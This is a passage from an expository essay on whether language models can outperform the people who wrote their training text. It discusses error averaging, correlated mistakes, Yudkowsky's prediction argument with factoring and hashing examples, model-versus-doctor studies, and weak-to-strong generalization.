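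About 20 of the 100 authors know any given fact, and the other 80 scatter their answers over many wrong entities, so the correct answer usually gets the most votes with about a fifth of the total. Averaging over only ten authors would be much less reliable, because about two would know a typical fact and about 11% of the facts would be unknown to all ten (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

Models trained on real text show some evidence of the same effect. Zhang and colleagues tested their theory mainly on chess games, but they also gave several language models a reading comprehension test based on Wikipedia articles. The models did better at lower temperatures. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the models outdid the people who wrote their training text, because nobody knows how those people would have scored.

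The invented world was also unusually favourable to averaging, because Abreu and colleagues drew each author's mistakes independently. They acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

### When most authors make the same mistake

Suppose instead that 30% of authors give the right answer to a question, 55% give the same wrong answer, and 5% give each of three other wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 30% of the time. At 0.5 this falls to 22.5%, and near zero the model is almost always wrong.

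| Authors' answers | Accuracy at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Near 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% right, four wrong answers at 10% each | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 28% right, four wrong answers at 18% each | 28% | 38% | 100% |
| 30% right, one wrong answer at 55%, three at 5% each | 30% | 22.5% | 0% |

The authors in the last row are right slightly more often than those in the row above, but the model ends up with the opposite result. Its result depends less on how often the authors are wrong than on whether they make the same mistakes.

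A real test mixes both kinds of question. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a theorem about votes between two answers when some situations mislead all the voters at once. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the situation makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose 70% of authors are right on each of 80 exam questions, but only 30% are right on each of the other 20. The average author scores 62%. A vote of eleven authors, drawn afresh for each question, scores about 75%, and adding more authors can't raise the score above 80%. A model near a temperature of zero would also score 80%, getting the same 20 questions wrong every time. It would still outdo all of its authors if the best of them scored less than 80%.

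To compare how training treats the two kinds of error, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small networks on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability that a network gave to it and to the errors that could have occurred. That share would be 50% in both versions if the network matched the frequencies in the text. For a network with 86 million parameters, it was 59% with random errors and 49% with a consistent false rule.

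The difference was larger when the networks wrote out a solution by always choosing the most probable next token. Networks trained on random errors solved 53% of the test problems, compared with 36% for those trained on the false rules. When the share of solutions that followed the false rules rose to 60%, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

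Theorem 1 assumes that the model matches the frequencies exactly, but the 59% shows that this network departed from them towards the correct answers. Training itself can therefore do a little of the averaging before anyone lowers the temperature, though networks with fewer than 86 million parameters did not show this effect on this set of problems. The result for consistent errors also had an exception, which Krestnikov cannot explain. The correct solution gained some advantage over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem.

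Real text contains plenty of errors that many authors share. TruthfulQA, a test that Lin and others published in 2022, showed that language models repeat common falsehoods.

### How often people and models err together

Statisticians can express the overlap between voters' mistakes as an effective number of votes. Let γ be the average correlation between the errors of two voters, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. A group of n voters then has

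n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

effective votes. This is the number of independent voters whose vote shares would fluctuate equally. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/γ. If γ is 0.2, a million voters count for no more than five independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research in which correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical for human forecasters. The limit is then between three and ten effective votes. The study also compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, which gives the three models together about 1.2 effective votes.

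Errors look more alike in forecasting than in a subject with settled answers. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster has erred in the same direction, even though none of them made an avoidable mistake. This affects both people and models, so the gap between the two groups still suggests that models' forecasts resemble one another more than people's do.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task without this problem. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items.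 If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

Kohli reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators across three datasets. These figures probably make people look more independent than they are, because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 annotators. If most of them made the same mistake, the key counted it as correct. The measurement can therefore detect errors made by a minority, but not those shared by the majority, which do the most damage to averaging.

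Models seem to share more errors as they improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of answers, from 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

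One likely reason is that these models learned from much of the same human writing and picked up its misconceptions. But the data don't rule out other explanations. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and an error in the answer key would make every model that gave the right answer appear to share a mistake.

The results are also relevant to future training text, since a program that writes some of it counts as an author. If ten thousand web pages repeat an answer from a few similar models, a predictor trained on them gets ten thousand votes for that answer but only about as much evidence as one or two independent authors would provide.

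### Giving some authors more weight

In 1979, long before language models existed, Dawid and Skene published a method for combining several people's judgements when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates each person's error rates from how often they disagree with it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the people who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In 2010 Raykar and others extended this approach to training a model directly on a crowd's unreliable labels.

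Such methods help when some people are careless and their mistakes are independent. But they infer reliability from agreement, so when people share an error, the methods overrate them and underrate those who know better. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method and an accuracy-weighted vote on the nine models. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

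A survey by Uma and others, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that models tend to do better when they train on everyone's conflicting labels than on only the majority label. A majority label doesn't show whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. A text predictor gets the full set of votes by default, because its training text contains the disagreements.

Neural networks can also memorise mistakes. In 2017 Arpit and others showed that they can learn entirely random labels, while Rolnick and others found that they can still learn the right pattern from data with a huge amount of label noise. Averaging relies on this ability to learn the pattern despite the noise. If a model instead memorises individual authors' mistakes, it loses the benefit of other authors' answers to similar questions.

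### Right answers that lose the vote

A correct answer can also lose the vote because authors express it in different ways. *DIANOIA* (2026), a study of systems that combine several AI agents, describes this problem in programming, where many different programs may solve the same task. If 60% of authors write a correct program but split equally among six versions, each version gets 10% of the vote and loses to a single wrong program that the other 40% write.

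Numerical estimates have a similar problem. The average of a hundred guesses at the number of sweets in a jar may be a number that nobody guessed. A text predictor near a temperature of zero gives the most common guess, which may well be a round number such as 500, rather than the average. To get the average, someone would have to sample many guesses from the model and do the arithmetic.

When a question has a short final answer, differences in wording are simple to handle. The user samples many solutions from the model, ignores how each one is written, and returns the most common final answer. This method, called self-consistency, is a vote among the model's own attempts. It cannot help if the right answer is in the minority, and *The Majority is not always right* (2025) notes that voting then amplifies the errors.

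*DIANOIA* treats a success rate below one half as dangerous. That threshold is correct when the errors all fall on one answer, but too strict when they are spread across several. In the invented world, a success rate of 20% was enough.

In other cases the right answer isn't among the votes at all. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models answer 150 competition mathematics questions, and took a vote among each model's 16 attempts at each question. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 attempts was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the attempts in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among the 16 answers could have corrected the other 57%.

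Asking the same model for eight more attempts almost never changed the result. It helped more to have the model write eight programs to solve the problem and run them. If at least six programs agreed on an answer different from the voted one, their answer replaced it. This corrected about 2.6 answers per hundred and made no correct answers wrong. A program's output depends on a calculation as well as on the model's probabilities, but the experiment does not establish that running the code caused the improvement.

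## Text that cannot be predicted without solving what its author could not

A model that outdoes the people who wrote its training text through breadth or averaging still draws on what people had already worked out. Training rewards going further if some of the text contains answers that its authors never worked out. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that plenty of text does. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether the difficulty of this task stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

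The argument that it doesn't has three premises.

1. A model's loss falls whenever it gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next.
2. Some text continues in a way that its author did not work out from the words before it.
3. A model that could work out the continuation from those words would give it a higher probability than a model with only the author's abilities.

Training rewards some abilities that the authors lack if three things are true: some text cannot be predicted without solving a problem its author could not solve, the preceding words are enough to work out what follows, and better predictions lower the loss. The third is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first two.

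*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, the earlier essay that rejects the human ceiling, defends the second premise in general terms. To predict the internet perfectly, a model would have to represent everything that causes the text, including both the people who write it and the world they write about. The essay asks readers to imagine that the whole universe wrote the internet and that humans are the parts of it that touch the keyboard. If the web contains games between chess engines, the loss on those games is the same whether a person or a program typed them in.

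Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, with a compact version of this idea, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. In a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive in March 2023, Sutskever said that a network trained on next words learns "some representation of the process that produced the text" (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*). He added that compressing statistical correlations really well takes a model of the world, even though the network may seem to learn only the correlations (transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Sutskever's claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's argument needs, because it describes what networks do learn, while the three premises concern only what would lower their loss.

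### Factoring in small numbers

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. To continue the line "8051, 83, 97" after the first comma, a model has to find the primes from their product, which is factoring. Whoever wrote the line only had to pick 83 and 97, multiply them, and put the result at the front. If the line were "83, 97, 8051", the model could also finish it by multiplying.

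We can measure the difference in bits by calculating the loss with base-2 instead of natural logarithms. A choice between two equally likely options then has a loss of one bit. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a model that can't factor and treats them all as equally likely gives 83 a probability of 1/21. Its loss is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. A model that can factor gives 83 a probability close to 1, so its loss is close to zero. The second prime, 97, is easier to predict than the first because it only requires dividing 8051 by 83.

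There are also stages in between. A model that has learned only that neither prime is above 97 can rule out every prime below 83, because 79 × 97 is only 7,663. Three candidates remain, and the loss falls to 1.6 bits. If the model has also learned that the list always puts the smaller prime first, it can rule out 97, because 97 × 97 is more than 8,051. That leaves two candidates and a loss of one bit, which a single division removes. Training works by small changes to the network, so it helps that each partial ability lowers the loss.

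With larger primes, guessing leads to a higher loss and factoring becomes far harder. The losses below assume that the model has no information about the first prime except its number of digits.

| Product | Cost of guessing the first prime | What factoring takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8051 | 4.4 bits | A few divisions |
| Two five-digit primes multiplied | 13 bits | At most 8,363 divisions |
| 260 digits (862 bits) | About 420 bits | About 4,900 days of work for one graphics processor |
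| 270 digits (896 bits) | About 440 bits | The public record, set in September 2026 |
| 617 digits (2,048 bits) | About 1,010 bits | More than anyone has publicly achieved |

The figure for 260 digits comes from Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, which puts the equivalent cost at about $414,000. Eric Lu of Cognition factored the number using a known algorithm, with help from AI coding agents. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor the 270-digit number. Multiplying the primes back together takes an ordinary computer a tiny fraction of a second.

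Standard keys for RSA, a widely used encryption system, contain 617-digit products. Factoring one with current technology and algorithms would take longer than the age of the universe, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026). In *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？*, 路老闆 (2026) looked into rumours that AI had broken such a key and found that no government, company or research team had announced doing so as of 5 December 2026. Private capabilities are less certain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies have told the US government about discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use, though government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

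### Hashes, and why producing a line is easier than predicting it

Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function instead of multiplication. A hash function turns any text into a short string of apparently random characters. Computing the hash of a text is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an arbitrary text from its hash. If a web page gives a hash followed by the original text, the predictor has to work out the text from the hash, even though the author only had to compute the hash from the text.

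Such pages exist. In November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted the hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper. The security researcher Michael Debono then posted a long title about quantum algorithms and lattices, and The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) confirmed that the title's hash matched the one Kobeissi had posted.

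A program can sometimes predict the text paired with a hash without cracking the hash algorithm, because it can hash its guesses and check for a match. Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can do this is therefore slightly too strong. If the text is a four-digit PIN, the program can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the one that matches, which avoids the 13.3 bits of loss from a blind guess. If the text is a title, the program could try every plausible combination of words, given a good enough idea of the subject. The search becomes hopeless only when the text is long and unpredictable.

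In both examples, producing a realistic line is much easier than predicting a particular one. Yudkowsky makes this point by comparing language models with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real data. Even if the second network could compute hashes, the first could produce samples that pass as real by making up a text, computing its hash, and putting the hash before the text.

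A language model that has learned the right probabilities can't use this trick. It assigns some probability to every product that could begin the line, and the sampling program draws one. The model then has to continue from that product without having started from its primes, so it must factor the number even if the user only wants a convincing list. It could avoid this by writing the primes earlier in the text, but the lines it was trained on don't do that.

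### Four sources of hidden information

Hidden information is anything the author had when writing that isn't in the preceding text. It comes from at least four sources, and the claim that no author could have solved the problem applies more literally to some of them than to others.

In the lists of primes and hashes, the author chose the answer first. The same is true of encrypted messages printed above their solutions and, more loosely, of riddles and detective stories. An author could factor 8051 without knowing its primes in advance. But as far as is publicly known, neither the author nor a panel of specialists with all the world's computers could find the primes given only a 617-digit product. Cryptographers chose such large problems because no feasible computation seems able to solve them, and Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't succeed with primes of significant size. These examples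 refute the ceiling argument, but they don't describe abilities that anyone expects a language model to gain.

A writer can also learn the answer by observing it, as when a reporter writes down who won an election or a scientist writes down what an experiment found. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, in which doctors keep records of a disease that nobody understands. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes both down. A model can predict the fever from the cough a little better than chance because the two often occur together. To do much better, it needs something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors don't have.

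Whether it is literally true that "no author could" predict the text depends on what the author is recording. An experienced doctor can often predict the course of influenza, but takes the patient's temperature anyway. No doctor can predict the fever in a new disease at the time of writing, but a panel of specialists might be able to after studying all the records together. A model that predicted the fever would be a candidate for depth only if such a panel failed. The essay on GPT-N mentions the genome of the next pandemic virus as something that people don't know and therefore can't have put on the internet. The genomes of past pandemic viruses are on the internet, though, and nobody could have written them down before sequencing a sample.

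Sometimes the answer in a text comes from a machine, such as the total in a spreadsheet, a computer's weather forecast or a chess engine's move. In these cases, it is true that no author could find the answer only if authors must work without the machine. In principle, a person could work through the program with pencil and paper, though a modern weather forecast would take many lifetimes. In practice, whether a human panel could match the text depends on whether the panel may use computers.

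Finally, text can be hard to predict because its author had more time than the model does. Much of what people publish took them hours or days, but Yudkowsky points out that GPT-4 has to predict each token in a couple of hundred serial steps, or however many layers it has. A person can take an hour to write a rap battle, while a model is trained to predict its lines on the fly. Authors also revise, so the first sentence of an essay may depend on a conclusion that the author reached much later.

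In this case the author did solve the problem, so "no author could" is true only under the predictor's conditions, with no drafts, no going back and a fixed amount of computation before each token. Most people would do badly under those conditions too. A model that succeeded under them would be remarkably fast, but it wouldn't have solved a problem that people can't.

The hidden information in the same text can come from different sources. Weis's page *RSA-896* (2026) prints the 270-digit number and then its two prime factors, so it is a real example of the text that Yudkowsky imagined. RSA Security made the number for a public challenge and, Scientific American explains, formed the challenge's numbers by multiplying secret primes. The company therefore started with the primes, which Weis got from a machine after a long calculation. A model predicting the page faces the same problem whoever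 wrote it. But the model may memorise the primes if its training text contains enough copies of the page, so only lines that it hasn't seen before reward the ability to factor.

### What can be inferred and what is chance

The third premise fails when the preceding text gives no clue to the continuation. Even the best possible predictor has a loss of one bit on the word after "I tossed a coin and it came up", and about 23.7 bits on the result of a lottery that draws six numbers from 49.

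The expected loss separates these cases exactly. If p(y) is the true probability of each continuation y, given the preceding text, and q(y) is the probability that the model gives it, then

expected loss = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y)).

The proof of Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 splits the loss into two parts, the text's own unpredictability and the extra loss from wrong probabilities. Training rewards an ability only if that ability reduces the second part.

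The list of primes is also partly random. Suppose its author picks two different two-digit primes at random for each line. There are 210 possible pairs, so no predictor can average a loss below log₂ 210, or 7.7 bits, per line. In the order "83, 97, 8051", the unpredictable part is the primes, which determine the product. In the order "8051, 83, 97", it is the product, which determines the primes. The lowest possible loss is the same in both orders, but reaching it takes multiplication in the first and factoring in the second.

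Yudkowsky's last example is harder to classify. Someone asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has perhaps read everything you ever posted on social media and that, after hearing the first three words, gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Such a mind could play you very convincingly, but that wouldn't mean it was only as intelligent as you. Working out that you would say "mongo" is extremely difficult, even though saying it took you no effort.

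A model that gives "mongo" a probability of 20% has a loss of 2.3 bits on that word, while a model that treats it as one of a million equally likely nonsense words has a loss of 19.9 bits. A model could probably close some of that gap, because people are bad at being random. When asked for a number from one to ten, for example, they choose seven much too often. But whether any model could reach 20% depends on whether the person's earlier writing contains traces of what led to the choice. If the choice depended on a passing brain state that no text records, it is pure chance to a text predictor. The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, who wrote a detailed criticism of the post, thinks that a mind capable of this prediction would be so far beyond even a superintelligence that the example mostly confuses people's intuitions. The example is weaker than factoring, where we know that the product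 determines the answer.

Yudkowsky argues that training teaches models to predict errors, which is different from making them. In the example of a hundred sentences about the capital of Switzerland, a model that assigns "Zurich" a 20% probability every time, matching the share of authors who write it, has an average loss of 0.72 bits. If it could tell from the preceding text which authors would get it wrong, its loss would approach zero. To do that, it would have to infer what each author believed, including mistakes the authors didn't know they were making.

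Kulveit agrees in part. He divides errors into systematic and random ones. He suggests that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to imitate the process that causes it, so a good predictor of human mistakes may contain something that works rather like a person. Predicting a random error is like predicting a lottery draw, and a model with limited resources would waste them by trying.

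### Whether predicting text is harder than being human

In the post, Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. Kulveit objects to this claim, though he agrees that the training task doesn't limit a model to human-level intelligence.

Kulveit objects that being human is also an open-ended prediction task. Part of a brain's work is to predict what its senses will report and adjust itself when it is wrong. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), describes predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory behind this idea, as a very close but not exact parallel to training on next tokens. The brain's task also has no limit on its difficulty. A friend of Kulveit's worked on the data that revealed the Higgs boson and needed a good model of particle collisions to predict what would appear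 on the screen. Unlimited versions of both tasks would require understanding everything in the universe that affects the data.

We could instead compare the tasks at a fixed level of performance. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is harder than predicting one's surroundings well enough to live an ordinary life, but Kulveit thinks this comparison tells us little, because no model predicts the internet almost perfectly. At realistic levels of performance, neither task is harder than the other. GPT-4 predicts text better than people do, but it couldn't do what a person does all day. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that a person can't memorise, but this doesn't make the phone more intelligent.

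One participant in the discussion gave an example of how misleading the difficulty of a task can be. In a game of rock, paper, scissors, a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without learning anything difficult.

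Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. The post responded to the argument for a human ceiling. When another commenter pointed out that almost any task is "harder than being human" in this sense, including computing the digits of pi, Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant it this way. The claim is therefore that training would still reward improvement in a model with exactly human abilities, because a more capable model would have a lower loss.

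Kulveit's objection defeats the ranking of the two tasks by difficulty, but not the argument in this form, whose conclusion he accepts. The ranking also doesn't support Yudkowsky's further claim that we should be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. As one reviewer of the post pointed out, that claim depends on the two tasks being different, not on which is harder. The same reviewer objected to the title because the post shows that the training task is prediction, but not that the trained model is a predictor rather than an imitator. Imitating people might be the best way for a network to predict them.

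The surviving argument also doesn't establish how strong the incentive is. Kulveit stresses that brains and language models both have limited resources, so they have to use them where doing so reduces errors the most. Suppose a training set of ten trillion tokens contains a million lines with 270-digit products, all different. A model that could factor them would save about 440 bits per line, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00004 bits per token. A network of limited size would probably gain more from learning almost anything else.

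It also matters whether partial progress towards an ability lowers the loss. One defender of Yudkowsky's post interpreted it as a claim about the loss gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network lower the loss, at the point where the model has roughly human abilities. Factoring fits this interpretation fairly well for small numbers, since knowing the rough size of the primes already saves several bits. Reversing a hash doesn't fit, because cryptographers design hash functions so that changing one letter of the text changes the hash completely. A nearly correct guess at the text therefore looks no better than a wild one. A model that could reverse hashes would have a lower loss, but small improvements towards that ability would barely reduce it.

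## Transcripts of experts at work

Lists of primes and hashes are a tiny part of what people write. Records of skilled work are far more common, and people often cite them as text that only a superhuman mind could predict. They argue that a model needs a surgeon's skill to predict the surgeon's next sentence, and that to predict thousands of specialists, it needs more skill than any one of them has. This argument is right about breadth, but greater depth improves prediction only for some sentences in these records.

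### One consultation, line by line

A medical record might begin with a 54-year-old woman telling her family doctor about a lump in her left breast. She mentions that she takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. The doctor asks about breast cancer in her family, examines her, and refers her to a clinic for scans and a biopsy. The doctor also suggests ibuprofen because the lump is sore. Ten days later the clinic adds that the biopsy found an invasive HER2-positive cancer, whose cells make too much of a protein called HER2. In the last line, an oncologist recommends chemotherapy and trastuzumab, a drug that targets this protein.

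Most family doctors could predict the questions and the referral, because they would do the same. The oncologist's advice is harder for them to predict, but another oncologist could, because it follows from published guidelines once the biopsy result is in the text. A model needs breadth to predict both doctors. It can learn the questions from thousands of other consultations and the treatments from oncology journals, and the context shows which kind of doctor is writing.

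The ibuprofen is a mistake, because it can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. If doctors in this situation suggest paracetamol 95% of the time and ibuprofen 5%, a model that has learned these frequencies recommends paracetamol at a low temperature. To give the mistake a probability above 5%, the model would need signs that this particular doctor has forgotten the warfarin, such as a long digression since the patient mentioned it. The model would then be using information the doctor overlooked to predict the doctor's error.

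Recognising the mistake can also help a model predict later lines. A pharmacist may phone to query the ibuprofen, or the patient may return with black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. A model that has learned that the two drugs are dangerous together will predict these lines better than one that has only learned what doctors tend to suggest. This still takes no depth, since the pharmacist also knows about the danger.

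The biopsy result came from a laboratory's examination of tissue from the lump, not from reasoning about the conversation. If 15% of such cancers are HER2-positive, a family doctor, an oncologist or a model with only that figure to go on has an average loss of 0.61 bits on the result. A model can do better only if the earlier text contains clues, and using those clues is evidence of depth only if a panel of specialists would have missed them.

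Some clues do seem to escape specialists, at least in images. *Deep learning-based prediction of HER2 status from breast diffusion-weighted MRI* compares a network with two clinical experts on 44 patients. The network reached an AUC of 0.91, and the experts reached 0.63 and 0.65. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test was small, and it did not show what a panel could learn from studying the same scans together. A text predictor would have less to work with than this network, because it would see only the radiologist's description of the scan, which probably leaves out whatever the experts missed.

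The model needs depth in this record only for the biopsy result and whatever the doctor felt during the examination. Experts at work mostly draw on knowledge their colleagues share, and they respond to the same conversation the model receives as input.

### Learning from doctors who disagree

Transcripts are hard to score, so the clearest early evidence that a model can outdo the experts it learned from comes from simpler records of expert judgement. Ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. In 2016 Gulshan and others trained a network on such grades. It detected 97.5% of the cases of moderate or worse disease and correctly ruled it out in 93.4% of the other images.

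The doctors who supply these grades are not very consistent. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, report that two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and that a doctor who graded an image again later gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time.

A network can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Guan and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits, for which they had the right answers. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.0% of new digits. When the researchers replaced half the labels with random wrong digits, the error rate rose only to 2.3%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it was 8.2%. Averaging still works at that point because the right digit gets 20% of the labels and each of the nine wrong digits only about 9%. But it needs a lot of data, and the researchers calculated that 60,000 labels this bad contain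 about as much information as 1,150 correct ones.

For the eye images, the researchers compared several ways of learning from 126,522 photographs. A network trained on the doctors' average grade got 23.8% of test images wrong. Another network predicted each doctor's grade and averaged the predictions, which reduced the error rate to 21.9%. Learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it further, to 20.6%. Letting the weights vary from image to image, which should help if some doctors are better at certain kinds of image, brought no further gain. The improvement therefore seems to have come from better averaging, not from breadth.

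The answer key was the consensus of three retina specialists who had discussed every disagreement, so the panel serves as the standard rather than a competitor. The study compares networks with one another and doesn't report how the individual doctors would have scored against the panel, so it uses none of the three baselines. The best network's 79% and the doctors' 55.4% aren't comparable, because the latter is how often two fallible doctors agree.

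A model can also learn one expert's habits. In *AI-Assisted Evaluation of Colon Cleanliness in Capsule Endoscopy Videos*, three physicians scored how clean the colon was in videos from a swallowed camera, and the researchers trained a separate model to copy each physician. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, kappa was 0.61 between a model and the physician it copied, and 0.55 between physicians. The models seem to have learned each physician's scoring habits, which training rewards when it is clear whose judgement the model must predict.

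### Language models against doctors

Most recent studies compare a language model with doctors working alone. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked for likely diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At triage, when the records contained the least information, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. By the time of admission, o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk to three patients. The version published in 2026 has similar headline figures, 67% and 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

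The study's other experiments used written cases. On five cases about treatment decisions, an early version of o1 had a median score of 86%, compared with 34% for doctors who could use their normal reference works. Throughout, the study compared the model with individual doctors, not necessarily the best ones. OpenAI also trained o1 to reason before answering, so text prediction alone doesn't explain the results.

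Microsoft's diagnostic program MAI-DxO had a larger lead. It directs a language model to simulate a panel of physicians who choose questions and tests step by step. On a set of difficult published cases, the program was right 85.5% of the time and doctors about 20%, according to heise online's *On the way to medical superintelligence*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed study has since found the program more accurate than generalist physicians under simulated conditions.

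Microsoft claimed in its 2025 announcement that the program combined "both breadth and depth of expertise" and in many respects exceeded any individual physician, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft used "depth" to mean detailed knowledge of a specialty. Some specialist already has that knowledge, so combining it with knowledge of other specialties is breadth as defined here. According to heise online, the company explained that no single doctor could cover the whole series of cases. The simulated panel was therefore competing with generalists who, in a hospital, would have called in a specialist.

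The result can also depend on which doctors the researchers choose. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, three language models answered questions about prenatal diagnosis. All three beat an attending physician, who scored 80%, but they did worse than a chief physician on the questions that required clinical reasoning. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, the best model scored 84% and the gastroenterologists scored between 38% and 69%, but the study included only four of them.

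A vote among several experts is harder for a model to beat than a single expert. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases for which doctors had submitted more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A weighted vote of the five models beat 85% of the individual doctors, but a vote of five doctors missed fewer diagnoses than any single model.

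| Who made the list | Cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| One doctor | 49% |
| One model | 34% to 54%, depending on the model |
| Five doctors, votes combined | 22% |

The comparison with one doctor favors the models because they always listed five diagnoses, whereas a doctor could stop at one. In the cases that the five doctors missed, the models still listed the right diagnosis 17% to 32% of the time, depending on the model, which is roughly 4% to 7% of all cases. A few of these may be examples of depth, but a specialist in the right field would probably have known the answer in most of them.

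*Detection of Acromegaly From Facial Images Using Machine Learning* compared a network that recognises the hormone disorder acromegaly from photographs of faces with the pooled judgement of twelve endocrinologists. Both had an AUC of 0.89.

None of these studies compared a model with specialists who could discuss each case. In other studies, panels of experts judge the answers, so a model gains marks by repeating any false belief the judges share. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior practitioners scored 16 models and 60 physicians on 60 cases. The best models outscored the physicians, which shows that they were better by the standards of the tradition.

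*Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a November 2026 announcement by the radiology software company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, reports that the company's models improved the detection of 50 conditions by about 40% on average, compared with radiologists' original reports. This result has a related limitation, because it counted only findings that other radiologists confirmed without knowing their source. The method can reveal what a tired or hurried radiologist overlooked, but not depth, since a sign of disease that no radiologist can see would not have counted.

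### A strong student with a weak teacher

In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model can outdo a single, much weaker supervisor (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2024). They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They measured success as

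performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. For the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

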